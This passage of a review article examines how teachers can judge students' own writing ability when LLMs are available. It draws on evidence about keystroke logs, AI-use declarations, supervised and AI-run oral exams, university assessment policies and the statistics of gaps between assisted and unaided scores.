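| Insertions into earlier sentences | 30 | 2 |

Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, turns the difference in pauses into a single number. A program scores how difficult each word is, for instance by how hard it is to predict, and measures the pause before it. It then ranks the words by difficulty and by pause, and calculates how well the rankings agree:

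ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a writer pauses for 0.2, 0.1, 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4 seconds before five words, listed from easiest to hardest. The pauses rank 2, 1, 5, 4 and 3, so the squared differences between the difficulty and pause ranks add up to 10, and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. But the copying values come from different people typing different texts, so some of the gap may reflect the task.

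Condrey also used logs from 4,971 essay writers to train a program on a rough version of this measure and six other typing features. The program would rate a genuine session as more likely to be real than a copied or faked one 83% of the time. That is well above chance but far too low to decide whether a particular student cheated.

### Logs of LLM-assisted writing

Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, collected keystroke logs from people writing with and without LLMs. One group of 34 answered questions alone and later typed out ChatGPT's answers. Another group of 90, mostly students in Delhi taking a course on LLMs, answered alone and later reworded an LLM's answers as they typed. Neither group could copy and paste.

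When people typed out answers word for word, a standard classifier misclassified 4% of one kind of text (genuine or assisted) and 12% of the other. Reworded answers were harder to detect, and the best detector misjudged about 17% of genuine work and about 17% of assisted work. Suppose a school used that detector on 1,000 essays, 700 of them genuine and 300 reworded from an LLM's text. It would correctly flag 249 and falsely flag 119, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent. The detector's true accuracy could be lower, because the assisted session always came second in the experiment, and people may type differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the assistance.

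The paper also reports error rates of 2% to 3% on writers the detector had not seen. Those rates come from the new logs combined with two older collections, and in one of these everyone copied passages from the same Steve Jobs speech. The detector could use features of the text such as word length and the number of nouns, so it may partly have learned to recognise the speech.

The detector performed much worse when Mehta and colleagues trained it on the older collections and tested it on the LLM-assisted answers, misclassifying 95% of either the assisted or the honest answers. By the paper's definitions, it accepted 95% of the assisted answers as genuine, but the overall score reported beside that figure doesn't fit this reading. If the paper has swapped its two error rates, the detector flagged 95% of the honest answers instead. Either way it would be useless, and a school that bought such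 a detector would also be using it on students and tasks it wasn't trained on.

Mehta and colleagues found that detectors using keystrokes worked much better than those that examined only the text. But they compared their detectors with the older program DetectGPT and a Llama model, both much weaker than the best current text detectors, so the study doesn't show that a keystroke log would beat Pangram on the same essays. Rajesh Kumar, one of the researchers, says keystroke detection isn't ready to decide misconduct cases alone and needs testing "in the wild" (Ferlazzo, 2026, *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*).

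People can also fake process records. When Mehta and colleagues generated artificial keystroke logs for assisted text, two of their three detectors classified more than 93% of them as genuine. After retraining on such forgeries, both detected all of them, but they might miss forgeries made another way. The third detector identified all the forgeries without retraining, though it made more mistakes with real writers in most of the other tests. Condrey argues that pauses are harder to fake when they have to match the difficulty of each phrase. That seems plausible for a student improvising at a keyboard, but less so for software that can analyze the text.

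Some testing companies already use keystroke data. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the Duolingo English Test that looks for copied typing in keystroke and mouse data and alerts human proctors. Dividing the work between software and proctors is sensible, and a test company can control the software that candidates type into. Homework is harder to monitor. Commercial authorship trackers typically report how much of a document the student typed or pasted and let the teacher replay the writing, but they can't detect what is on a second screen. A report that a student typed 100% of an article is accurate even if she copied it from her phone.

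### Version histories and saved chats

A version history, which is a series of saved states of a document, contains less detail than a keystroke log, but many writing programs keep one automatically. If an 80-word introduction to the tai chi article appeared within a minute, the teacher would have a reason to ask about it, because adults in a very large typing study that Condrey cites averaged 52 words a minute. The Purdue system for programming homework similarly checked for sudden blocks of new code.

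Chat logs show more about the help a student received. At Middlebury, for instance, researchers could use them to identify the students who had ChatGPT do the work.

Those researchers had the logs because they supplied the accounts. A student working at home chooses which conversations to hand in and can leave out any with a second chatbot. Teachers would also have a lot to read. The Hong Kong students whose screens Woo and colleagues recorded averaged almost nine prompts each. At that rate, a teacher with a class of 30 could expect about 260 prompts per assignment, plus the replies.

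An article on a Times Higher Education site argues that a table of prompts or a long appendix of transcripts does little to show a student's judgement. This is true if the student only attaches them, but a teacher could still use a transcript to prepare questions, such as why the student rejected the chatbot's second suggestion.

Some students would like teachers to see more of their process. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report on a survey and focus groups with British students, quotes one who wants to submit notes alongside essays. A design student described a course that requires a research folder of 100 to 200 pages with analysis on every page. Requirements like these make outsourcing more work, but an LLM can also write notes and early drafts. A folder is therefore better evidence if the teacher has seen it develop.

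### Colouring the chatbot's sentences

Students can also mark the AI's contribution themselves. Susanto and colleagues had students highlight anything that an LLM had written or "substantially revised". A reader can then see whether the AI text is an introduction, a few phrases or nearly everything, and a researcher can count the highlighted words. Highlighting takes almost no effort and doesn't require surveillance.

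The colours probably carry information. Articles with a larger share of highlighted text scored as more difficult on the readability formulas, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. There would be little reason to expect this if students had highlighted passages at random.

But the percentages are less exact than they look. Suppose the girl highlights 100 of her 400 words, for an AI share of 25%. If she also had a chatbot reword another 150 words and no longer remembers which, the true share is about 63%. Students had up to two weeks to revise, long enough to forget such changes, and they had to decide for themselves what counted as a substantial revision. One student might highlight a sentence after a chatbot changed two words, while another might consider the same sentence her own.

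The method also misses ideas that come from a chatbot. If a chatbot supplied five benefits of tai chi and the girl wrote her own sentence about each, she could honestly leave the whole article unhighlighted.

Students in the study were allowed to use LLMs and had no obvious reason to hide their use. In a graded course that limits AI text, marking it with the same colours could mean admitting to breaking the rules. The students wrote in Google Docs and shared their documents with a researcher, so in a similar project teachers could compare some of the highlighting with the version history. A large unhighlighted block that appeared all at once would be worth asking about.

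### How often do students declare AI use?

Many universities ask for a written declaration instead. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* recommends that students state whether they used generative AI and confirm that they followed the university's policy. Princeton and Georgetown ask students to explain in detail how they used AI in their submissions, according to QS Insights Magazine.

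Students' first answers about whether they used AI can be badly wrong. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) reports that of 219 students at the London School of Economics who declared whether they had used AI for an assessment in 2023–24, only 37 (17%) first said yes. When the course team asked again, 55 of the 182 who had said no changed their answer, bringing the total to 42%. About 60% of the students who eventually reported using AI had therefore denied it at first, and others may have used it without ever reporting it.

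Some of the 55 may not have been lying the first time. Grammarly was one of the two tools students declared most often, and someone who had used it to check spelling might not have thought of it as AI. Declared users' grades did not differ significantly from those of other students, but this is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the other students probably included undeclared users.

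Non-declaration was even more common in a study by Chahna Gonsalves of King's College London, in which 74% of students failed to declare AI use although they had to, according to a Loughborough University blog post. The post notes that students may misunderstand or forget the rules, as well as conceal what they did. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities, in which 67% of AI users said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to. This sounds more reassuring, but it concerns intentions, and students can more easily promise to follow a rule than admit to having broken one.

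Some students fear that declaring AI use will lower their marks. A languages student told Wonkhe that a declaration could affect how lecturers mark the work. This fear is reasonable, because the admissions officers described earlier gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Another student, who was required to declare that she had not used AI, felt that the university wanted her to lie. Wonkhe presumes, without data, that the heaviest users are the least likely to declare their use honestly. If so, a teacher who adjusted marks for declared help would mostly penalise light users.

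A declaration would probably work better if it included specific questions, such as "Did a chatbot reword any paragraphs?", and did not affect the mark. Even then, it would cover only the help the student remembers and is willing to report.

### Writers who type differently

The usual signs of composing don't fit everyone. Condrey lists many exceptions, including people with motor impairments, blind writers who use screen readers, children still learning to type and people who dictate. A dictated paragraph may appear in the document all at once, like a pasted one. Stress and tiredness also change typing.

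Second-language writers pause longer to find words, and Condrey warns that this could make even their copying look like composing. Their honest work could also look like copying, because a student who drafts on paper, or works out her sentences in Cantonese first, might type the final English version quickly and with few changes.

Condrey's measure is partly protected against this kind of bias because it compares each writer's pauses with her other pauses in the same session, so a slow typist can still score high. Condrey also cites research on large writing assessments by Jiang and colleagues, who found negligible differences in the fairness of keystroke detectors between demographic groups, apart from small ones by gender. This is encouraging, but test-takers type under standard conditions, which makes them easier to treat alike than pupils who do homework on phones, shared laptops and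 assistive devices.

Disabled students may also have more to lose from a complete record. In Wonkhe's focus groups, students with dyslexia and ADHD described AI as the most effective support they had found for organising their thoughts. One used AI to build a framework for a 6,000-word dissertation and then wrote within it. Her records would show that AI planned much of the structure, and a marker who didn't know why she had used it might treat this as outsourcing.

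Keystroke logs are sensitive data for everyone. They can preserve sentences that a writer deleted so that no one would read them. Typing rhythm can also identify people, and Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to recognise someone among 1,000 users. Condrey suggests storing only the timings, rounded to five thousandths of a second. This changes a gap of a tenth of a second by up to 5% but a one-second pause by less than 0.5%, so it should obscure a writer's typing rhythm more than her planning pauses. He has estimated the effect on privacy but not tested it. Schools also need students' consent, which is hardly voluntary if students who refuse can't get a mark.

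### Judging skill from the process

A teacher who is sure who wrote an essay might still want a record of the writing process, because the finished text doesn't show how the student drafted and revised it. The record could show whether the student reorganises the argument or only fixes spelling, and could perhaps reveal the student's own ability when a score earned with AI assistance doesn't.

To measure ability, a feature of the log has to be reasonably consistent for the same student. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing*, tested this with 8,576 pieces of classwork by 423 American pupils in grades 7 and 8. For each feature, they calculated

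stability = variance between pupils ÷ (variance between pupils + variance within pupils)

Within each school and grade, most features of a single writing session, including many measures of revision, had a reliability at or near zero. The few that reached 0.4 or more mostly measured how fast pupils typed within words or moved from one word to the next, and the highest reliability was 0.68.

An unstable feature can become useful when a teacher averages it over many sessions. If its stability is 0.1, the average of 20 sessions (roughly what each pupil contributed) has a reliability of 20 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 0.69. Averaging doesn't help if the true stability is zero. But the paper's many estimates of zero are hard to reconcile with its other models, which showed lasting differences between pupils for every feature they covered, so the true values may be small and positive.

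How much a pupil revises varies a lot from one task to the next, so the same pupil's logs for a lab report and a story can look very different. A teacher who sees far fewer revisions than usual in a pupil's log might therefore be wrong to suspect copying.

The stable features are weak indicators of writing quality. Pupils in the top band of the previous year's state tests paused about 5% less within words than pupils in the "basic" band, and about 8% less at clause breaks. Typing practice could account for some of these small differences. If a school used typing speed as evidence of writing ability, its scores would partly reflect typing skill instead (construct-irrelevant variance).

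Because the test scores came from the year before, the study can't show whether process features predict later unaided scores. Babalola and colleagues cite earlier research in which typing data improved predictions of writing quality. That is promising, but predicting an essay's quality from its own log is easier than predicting the quality of a supervised essay written months later. A convincing test would record students' ordinary writing for a term, give them an unaided essay at the end, and check whether the logs predicted the result better than their earlier marks did. It would also need to include students who wrote with LLMs, since a link between pauses and skill in unaided writing may not hold when a chatbot writes some of the text.

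Feedback can rest on weaker evidence than a mark or an accusation, because a student can ignore feedback that is wrong. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), researchers gave learners feedback from an LLM that used the finished essay, keystroke data and a snapshot of the text every three minutes. They then asked where the feedback had described the learners' writing process correctly and where it had misread it or left something out. A four-minute pause, for example, might mean that a student was stuck, was planning her next paragraph or had left her desk.

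## What do supervised writing and oral questioning add?

If the girl with the tai chi article writes her next one in a classroom, without a phone or a chatbot, her teacher doesn't have to work out who wrote it. The mark again reflects her own English, at least for the kind of writing she can do there in the time allowed.

A dispute at Brown University in the United States shows how much marks can change when an exam is supervised, though these were economics exams, not essays. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano gave his class a take-home midterm and trusted them not to use books or other help. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, although he considered the exam harder than his earlier midterms, which had averaged between 65 and 80. He then announced a supervised final. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the final, and the 59 who sat it averaged 48.8.

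Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the 59 pairs of marks. The fall in the average proves little, because students also had three hours for the final instead of eleven, and it may have been harder. But those changes should have lowered most marks by similar amounts and left students in roughly the same order, with the two exams correlating at about 0.4 to 0.7. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.59 between supervised and unsupervised scores in a study they cite of about 2,000 students from before ChatGPT. A high midterm mark therefore gave almost no indication of who would do well under supervision. Widespread use of AI would explain this, but so would a final that tested largely different material, and the marks can't show which happened.

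### Timed essays

A timed essay shows whether a student can plan a short text, find the words and write accurate sentences without help. It takes little staff time, because one invigilator can watch a whole class. If a teacher only wants to know who needs more work on tenses, 40 minutes of supervised writing is probably enough.

Supervised writing shows much less about research and revision. A student who is good at finding sources and improving an argument over two weeks has little chance to show those skills in the two hours that Hong Kong's candidates get to write about 600 words.

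Writing speed also affects the mark. Suppose a candidate writes 15 words a minute by hand and types 40. She needs 40 minutes to write 600 words on paper but only 15 on a keyboard, so typing leaves her 25 more minutes to plan and revise. A classmate who types slowly might do better on paper. A school that compares typed homework with a handwritten exam is therefore comparing two ways of writing as well as two levels of help.

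Second-language writers also lose time searching for words, which is easier to defend in an English exam than in a history exam.

Anxious students tend to do worse in exams, though the average relationship is modest. Topaz and Bahl cite a synthesis of 562 studies in which test anxiety correlated at −0.29 with test scores and −0.15 with course grades. Some of this correlation may arise because students who expect to do badly are more anxious. Some disabled students face a much larger disadvantage. *The off-ramp*, on the blog themindfile, argues that timed, supervised tasks particularly disadvantage students with visual or motor impairments, dyslexia or ADHD. Universities offer adjustments such as extra time, but students usually have to disclose and prove a condition, which many prefer not to do.

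### Locked-down computers and longer tasks

A locked-down computer blocks other programs and websites while the student writes. She can rearrange paragraphs and correct sentences as she would at home, and the examiner can load a few sources for her to use. Will Bateman, a law professor at the Australian National University, wants universities to invest in secure exam devices like these instead of sending everyone back to written exams in halls, according to IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on interviews by The Guardian.

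The software can't block a phone next to the computer, so someone still has to watch the room. Webcams are a partial substitute. Topaz and Bahl describe a study of 648 students in two online courses. Average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam supervision than in earlier terms without it. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to less cheating, but being filmed may also have made students nervous.

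AI glasses have made even invigilated exams less secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports on a case in New Zealand that an expert called "the tip of the iceberg". Invigilators can collect phones at the door, but they can't collect everyone's glasses, because many students need them to read the exam paper.

Writing over several supervised sessions can test some of the writing process that a single timed essay leaves out. Students might take notes from supplied sources in the first hour, write a draft in the second and revise it in the third, with the teacher keeping their papers between sessions. The teacher could instead use the three hours for three separate essays, which would give a more reliable mark. If one essay has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.6 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about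 0.82. The teacher therefore has to choose between covering more of the writing process and measuring a narrower skill more precisely.

A student can also go home between sessions, ask a chatbot for a better argument and memorise it. She still writes her own sentences in class, but the ideas may not be hers. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* suggests combining a series of short supervised tasks with a conversation for a humanities writing project, which would help with this. It is only a suggestion, so it isn't evidence of how well the combination works.

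### Questions about a finished essay

Some teachers let students write at home and then question them about what they wrote. Emily Hammer, who teaches Middle Eastern languages and cultures at the University of Pennsylvania, now pairs written papers with oral exams, as Fortune (2026) reports. The girl's teacher could ask why she put the health benefits of tai chi before its history, or what she meant by a particular phrase. A student who pasted in an article without reading it properly will struggle to answer.

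Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) say in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* that many of their students at New York University handed in thoughtful project reports but could not explain a single decision in them.

However, a good answer shows that a student understands her essay, not that she could have written it. The girl could study a chatbot's article for half an hour and then discuss it well. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a student who rehearses until she can answer any follow-up question has learned the material. That is reasonable for their course on managing AI products, but in an English course the student still wouldn't have shown that she can write an accurate paragraph.

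A teacher can also make the opposite mistake, because a student who wrote every word may still explain the work badly, especially in a second language. One international student in the New York course said the difficulty was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". The Hong Kong teacher could ask the questions in Cantonese if the aim is only to check that the girl understands her article.

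Conversations also take a lot of staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an introductory computing course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 hours, or 17 minutes per student for ten minutes of questions. At that rate, a teacher with a class of 30 would need more than eight hours. The University of Queensland held some oral exams in the evening and at weekends, and many students objected.

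Human examiners can be inconsistent as well. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite research on a British clinical exam for doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. They also cite a study in which 28 people graded beginners' programming with the same rubric and hardly agreed.

### Oral exams run by AI

Several universities have tested whether an LLM can do the questioning. Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a voice system for the final exam in their course, with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. The system asked each student about their own project and then about a business case from the course. Three LLMs marked each transcript separately. They then read one another's marks and reasons and revised their own marks, and one of them produced the final grade.

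Sarne and colleagues examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel on programs they had written. An LLM read each student's code and asked three questions about particular lines, making the next question easier or harder depending on the answer. Students typed their replies in a room that was recorded but had no invigilator. Challen and Zilles used typed conversations in an 11-student course in Illinois, and one of these conversations was part of a supervised exam.

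| Exam | Students | Length | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners, introductory computing course | 628 | Two conversations of 5 minutes | About 17 minutes of staff time |
| Human examiners, another course that Challen and Zilles cite | 40 | Not given | About 30 minutes of staff time |
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos, spoken | 73 | 22 and 30 minutes on average in the two terms | $0.29 and $0.96 for marking, plus a $99 monthly voice subscription |
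| Sarne and colleagues, typed | 247 | 16 minutes | At most $1.37 per exam on average |
| Challen and Zilles, typed | 11 | 20 minutes | About $0.25 |

The AI costs don't include the four to eight hours Ipeirotis and Rizakos spent setting up the exam, or any checking by staff. Even so, cost is no longer a good reason to rule out oral questioning in a large course.

The meaning of the marks is less clear. In New York, the three LLMs agreed closely after discussing each exam. Their agreement across the five marking criteria was 0.86 in the first term and 0.90 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the discussion it was 0.52 and 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.80. The pre-discussion figures are a better guide to how far separate markers would agree, because markers who have read each other's reasons are no longer independent. None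 of these figures measures whether a student would get a similar mark on a different case or another day.

The instructor and an assistant also graded the first 36 exams. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient LLM, but he accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this was an informal check and that they haven't established validity.

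Sarne and colleagues have better evidence that oral marks contain information the finished work doesn't. Students were allowed to use AI when they wrote their programs. Their oral scores had a correlation of 0.42 with their average grade across the degree, but almost none (−0.07) with the quality of their submitted code. The average grade is an imperfect measure because it may include assisted coursework, and the researchers did not compare the AI's marks with human examiners' marks. By design, a student who used AI and can explain every decision gets a high mark, so the mark doesn't show whether she could have written the program alone.

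AI examiners also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. In the first New York term, 31% of the system's questions combined several questions, although a software check reduced this to 11% in the second. The system also mistook silence for a dropped call and asked "Are you there?" while students were thinking, which is particularly unhelpful for someone working out an answer in a second language. Challen and Zilles found that their system needed to get better at crediting students only for their own ideas, not for ideas contained in its questions.

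In the two New York terms, 70% and 66% of students who answered a survey agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding, but 83% and 63% found it more stressful than a written exam. Some students with anxiety found the AI less stressful than a typical exam.

The New York students took the exam at home and recorded themselves, so the conditions weren't fully controlled. Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that a fluent student could go undetected while repeating answers heard from a second AI through an earpiece. An AI can take over the examiner's questioning more easily than it can replace a supervised room.

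### Can instructions do the same job?

Supervision is expensive, and many universities have instead told students which uses of AI are allowed for each assignment. A common scheme uses traffic light colours, with red for no AI, amber for some uses and green for free use. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue in *Talk is cheap* that such schemes create an "enforcement illusion". Police and cameras enforce real traffic lights, but a student at home can ignore an amber label and nobody will know. They say that only changing the task itself, rather than what teachers tell students, can make the mark trustworthy.

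Asking students for more documentation doesn't necessarily help. *The Death of Take-Home Assessment in the Era of GenAI* describes an audit of 25 group assignments in cybersecurity management, for which students had to submit logs of their AI use and written reflections. Only three assignments left a record that an auditor could largely follow, and none allowed the auditors to trace every claim the students made about the AI's output.

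Carrigan (2026) is sympathetic to Corbin and colleagues' argument but worries that redesigning assessment with the money universities have would take so long that trust in degrees could collapse first. He asks how universities can keep using instructions in the meantime without putting off the larger changes.

Both points seem right, because they concern different purposes. An instruction such as "write your own draft before asking for feedback" can help an honest student learn, but an employer or a teacher can't tell from it which students followed it.

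### Supervised checks and open tasks

*The Sydney Assessment Framework*, which the University of Sydney began using in the second semester of 2025, puts every assessed task into one of two "lanes". Secure tasks are supervised in person, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. They include exams, tests, practical work, supervised writing and oral questioning. Open tasks include essays, reports and most other work done at home. Teachers can advise students on how to use AI in open tasks but can't forbid it, and students must acknowledge their use.

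The University of Sydney wants to check at several points during a degree whether students have the main abilities the degree promises. It doesn't require a secure task in every course, partly because supervising everything would cost too much. In 2024 its students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions but sat formal exams and tests only about 287,000 times, though teachers also supervised some other work in class. In its *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence*, the university expects the full change to take two or three years, starting with final-year assessments.

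That order makes sense for protecting the value of a degree, but a university would still need an early English test, like the one at Auckland, to find first-year students who need language support.

The University of Melbourne's *Assuring learning at Melbourne* sets a simpler rule, requiring secure tasks to provide at least half the marks in each subject unless a degree has an approved alternative. Unlike Sydney, Melbourne still lets teachers restrict AI in open tasks.

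Basing half the marks on supervised work may not be enough. If the two halves count equally and the pass mark is 50, a student who gets 85 for assisted essays needs only 15 in the supervised half to pass. The rule protects the result only if students must also pass the supervised half. Some departments at Sydney are considering this requirement, along with marking open tasks simply as pass or fail.

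Other universities are adopting similar designs. *Two Lanes, One Question*, a guide from the University of Auckland's students' association (AUSA), says the two-lane approach will apply across that university by 2027. The University of Newcastle in Australia phased in minimum rules for secure assessment during 2026.

These documents set out rules, and it is too early to say whether students now learn more or marks have become more accurate. Sydney's guidance says that students who use AI to bypass learning in open tasks will fail the secure ones. They may well fail, but the prospect of failing won't necessarily change how they work. The Chinese pupils described earlier sat closed-book exams every month, yet most of those who had used AI for more than five months still outsourced their homework to it.

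### The move away from take-home work

Princeton University scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 in spring 2026, a fall of 71%. Take-home exams had outnumbered in-person finals a year earlier, according to the student newspaper (quoted in UCLA Faculty Association, 2026). In-person exams increased by more than half between spring and autumn 2025. But the number of papers, projects and presentations also increased by 61 in a year, so some teachers may have replaced one unsupervised task with another.

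Under Princeton's honour code, students had taken exams without invigilators since 1893. On 11 May 2026, the faculty voted almost unanimously to supervise all in-class exams (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). The proposal cited concern about widespread cheating with AI.

Schools are starting to limit take-home work too. In September 2026 the government of New South Wales announced a limit for the Higher School Certificate, the Australian state's school-leaving qualification. Under the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026), schools may set only one take-home task, worth no more than 15% of the marks for school-based assessment. This restricts how much an LLM can inflate a pupil's total, even if nobody detects its use. If an LLM raised a pupil's mark on that task from 50% to 90%, her school-based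 total would rise by 6 percentage points.

### Does supervision narrow what students learn?

Students put most effort into work that earns marks, as Sydney's guidance acknowledges. If most marks come from short supervised tasks, teachers may spend more time preparing students for them and less on long essays that need research and several drafts. Ipeirotis and Rizakos reject closed-book exams for their course because the open-ended questions that make the course worthwhile wouldn't work in a timed exam without materials.

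The loss could be greater for students who depend on technology. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn with the tools that universities now treat as a threat. A supervised essay without those tools may measure the effect of removing them. A university could allow an approved tool on a locked-down computer in a history exam, but that is harder to allow in a test of unaided writing.

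A reader who replied to themindfile's essay objects that secure assessment needn't mean a single handwritten exam. Students can have several attempts, feedback and a choice of formats, and the supervisor can be a teacher who supports them. This fairly answers the claim that supervision has to be harsh, but every extra attempt and format takes staff time. Two teachers at the Australian National University told The Guardian that staff were having to change their assessments in a hurry with little training, so many staff will probably choose a timed exam because they already know how to run one.

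## Can comparing assisted and unaided work recover the learner's own ability?

A teacher who has both a supervised essay and an assisted one from the same student can compare the two marks. Suppose the girl who got 12 out of 15 for her tai chi article writes a similar one in class without a chatbot and gets 4. The 8-mark difference estimates how much the chatbot inflated her mark, provided the two tasks were equally hard and she had about the same amount of time for each.

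Only the supervised mark measures the learner's own English. The assisted mark adds information about how much her work changes with help, but it also adds error.

### How far to trust one student's gap

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the usual formula for the reliability of a difference between two scores:

reliability of the difference = (r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁₂) ÷ (2 − 2r₁₂)

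Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. The formula assumes that both sets of scores have the same variance. If each essay score has a reliability of 0.8 and the two scores correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of (1.6 − 1.2) ÷ (2 − 1.2), or 0.5. So error accounts for a fifth of the variance in each set of scores but half of the variance in the differences.

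Subtracting one mark from the other removes whatever the two have in common. *The reliability paradox* explains that this is mostly real differences between people, and that the errors in both marks remain.

For one student, the error can be as large as the gap between the assisted and unaided marks. If each mark has an error SD of 1.5, the gap has an error SD of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, so it is uncertain by about 4 marks either way. The girl's gap of 8 is compatible with inflation of about 4 to 12 marks, and a classmate with a gap of 3 may have had no inflation.

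The average for a class is much more certain. With these figures, the average gap among 30 students is uncertain by about 1.1 marks either way, so a school can estimate how much AI inflates its homework marks on average long before it can do so for any one pupil. Reliability can also be low when the measurement is good. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that if everyone changes by the same amount, the reliability of the difference scores is close to zero even with a perfect measure, because those scores don't vary between people.

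Gaps are more reliable when students truly differ a lot in how much they gain. Suppose half a class gains nothing because they write their own homework, and the other half gains 8 marks. The true gaps then have a variance of 16 and the errors have a variance of 4.5, so the reliability rises to 0.78. Gaps are still subject to regression to the mean, as single scores are. With a reliability of 0.5, students whose gap is 6 marks above average would be only about 3 above average if they did both tasks again.

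If the teacher mainly wants to know how well the girl writes alone, marking the assisted essay helps very little. With the same reliabilities and correlation, and an ability SD of 3, an estimate from one supervised essay has a typical error of about 1.3 marks. Adding the assisted mark, weighted optimally, reduces the error to 1.2, while adding a second supervised essay instead would reduce it to 1.0.

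### What the Brown exam marks can and can't prove

The economics exams at Brown University, described earlier, led to a public argument about such a gap. The professor, Serrano, concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. He called it "basically impossible" to explain the data without "massive cheating" (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*). Topaz and Bahl tested how far the marks could support his claims.

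Topaz and Bahl began with a permutation test, in which a computer repeatedly shuffles the final exam marks among the 59 students at random and recalculates the correlation with the midterm each time. In 100,000 shuffles, 95% of the correlations fell between −0.25 and 0.26, so the real correlation of 0.06 was consistent with random pairing. To find out whether the test could have missed a real link, they also ran it on simulated classes. It detected the link in at least 93% of classes when the link was as strong as they would expect between two ordinary exams, but in only 23% when it was weak, with a correlation of about 0.16. The marks are therefore good evidence against a link of normal strength between the exams, but a weak one remains possible.

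The spread of individual changes supports the same conclusion. If the final was simply harder or more stressful, the changes should have had a standard deviation of about 11, but it was 22.8, and the changes ranged from a gain of 4 marks to a loss of 100. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes with the same two averages as the real one, in which everyone's expected mark fell equally. These classes matched the real pattern only if the exams were so unreliable that more than half of the differences in marks were noise.

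However, the pattern can also appear without any cheating if the two exams test unrelated abilities. In simulations that assumed this, about 41% of classes had a correlation as low as the real one and changes at least as spread out. The students' answers are better evidence of AI use. For one problem, many students wrote the same convoluted solution that ChatGPT produced when the teaching staff tested it.

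Nobody can work out from the marks how many students cheated, either. Topaz and Bahl fitted a statistical model that treats the class as a mixture of students whose two marks are linked and students whose two marks are unrelated. The best fit put 96.5% of the weight on unrelated marks. This can't be read as the share of students who cheated, because in simulated classes with no cheating the average weight still ranged from 16% to 85%, depending on how the researchers had set up the class.

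The marks are even less informative about a single student. A student whose mark fell from 100 to 0 may have given up and handed in a blank paper, and a student who used AI on the midterm may have done well on the final by luck. Topaz and Bahl decline to calculate a score for each student because it would look like evidence against individuals.

A writing teacher's test would be even weaker. In a class of 30, chance alone can produce a correlation as high as 0.36 between homework and supervised scores. And if the homework was a magazine article and the supervised task was a story, a low correlation might only mean that different pupils are good at different kinds of writing.

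### Estimating two abilities at once

Subtracting one score from another treats ability with AI as ability alone plus a bonus. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, instead estimate the two abilities separately. They used existing data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Most answered three questions alone and then nine more with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. There were 396 questions in total, and different people answered the same question alone and with AI. The model is

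alone: P(correct) = f(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with AI: P(correct) = f(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P(correct) is the probability that person i answers question j correctly.
- θᵢ (theta) is the person's ability alone.
- κᵢ (kappa) is the person's ability with the AI they were given.
- βⱼ (beta) is how hard the question is for people working alone.
- γⱼ (gamma) is how much harder or easier it becomes, relative to other questions, when they have AI.
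- f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. An x of 0 gives 50%, and an x of 1 gives 73%.

Suppose someone with a θ of 0 answers a question with a β of 1. Alone, she has a 27% chance of getting it right. If her κ is 0.8 and the question's γ is −0.5, her chance with AI is f(0.3), or 57%. Because many people answer the same questions, the model can separate a question's difficulty from a person's ability, which simply comparing two scores can't do.

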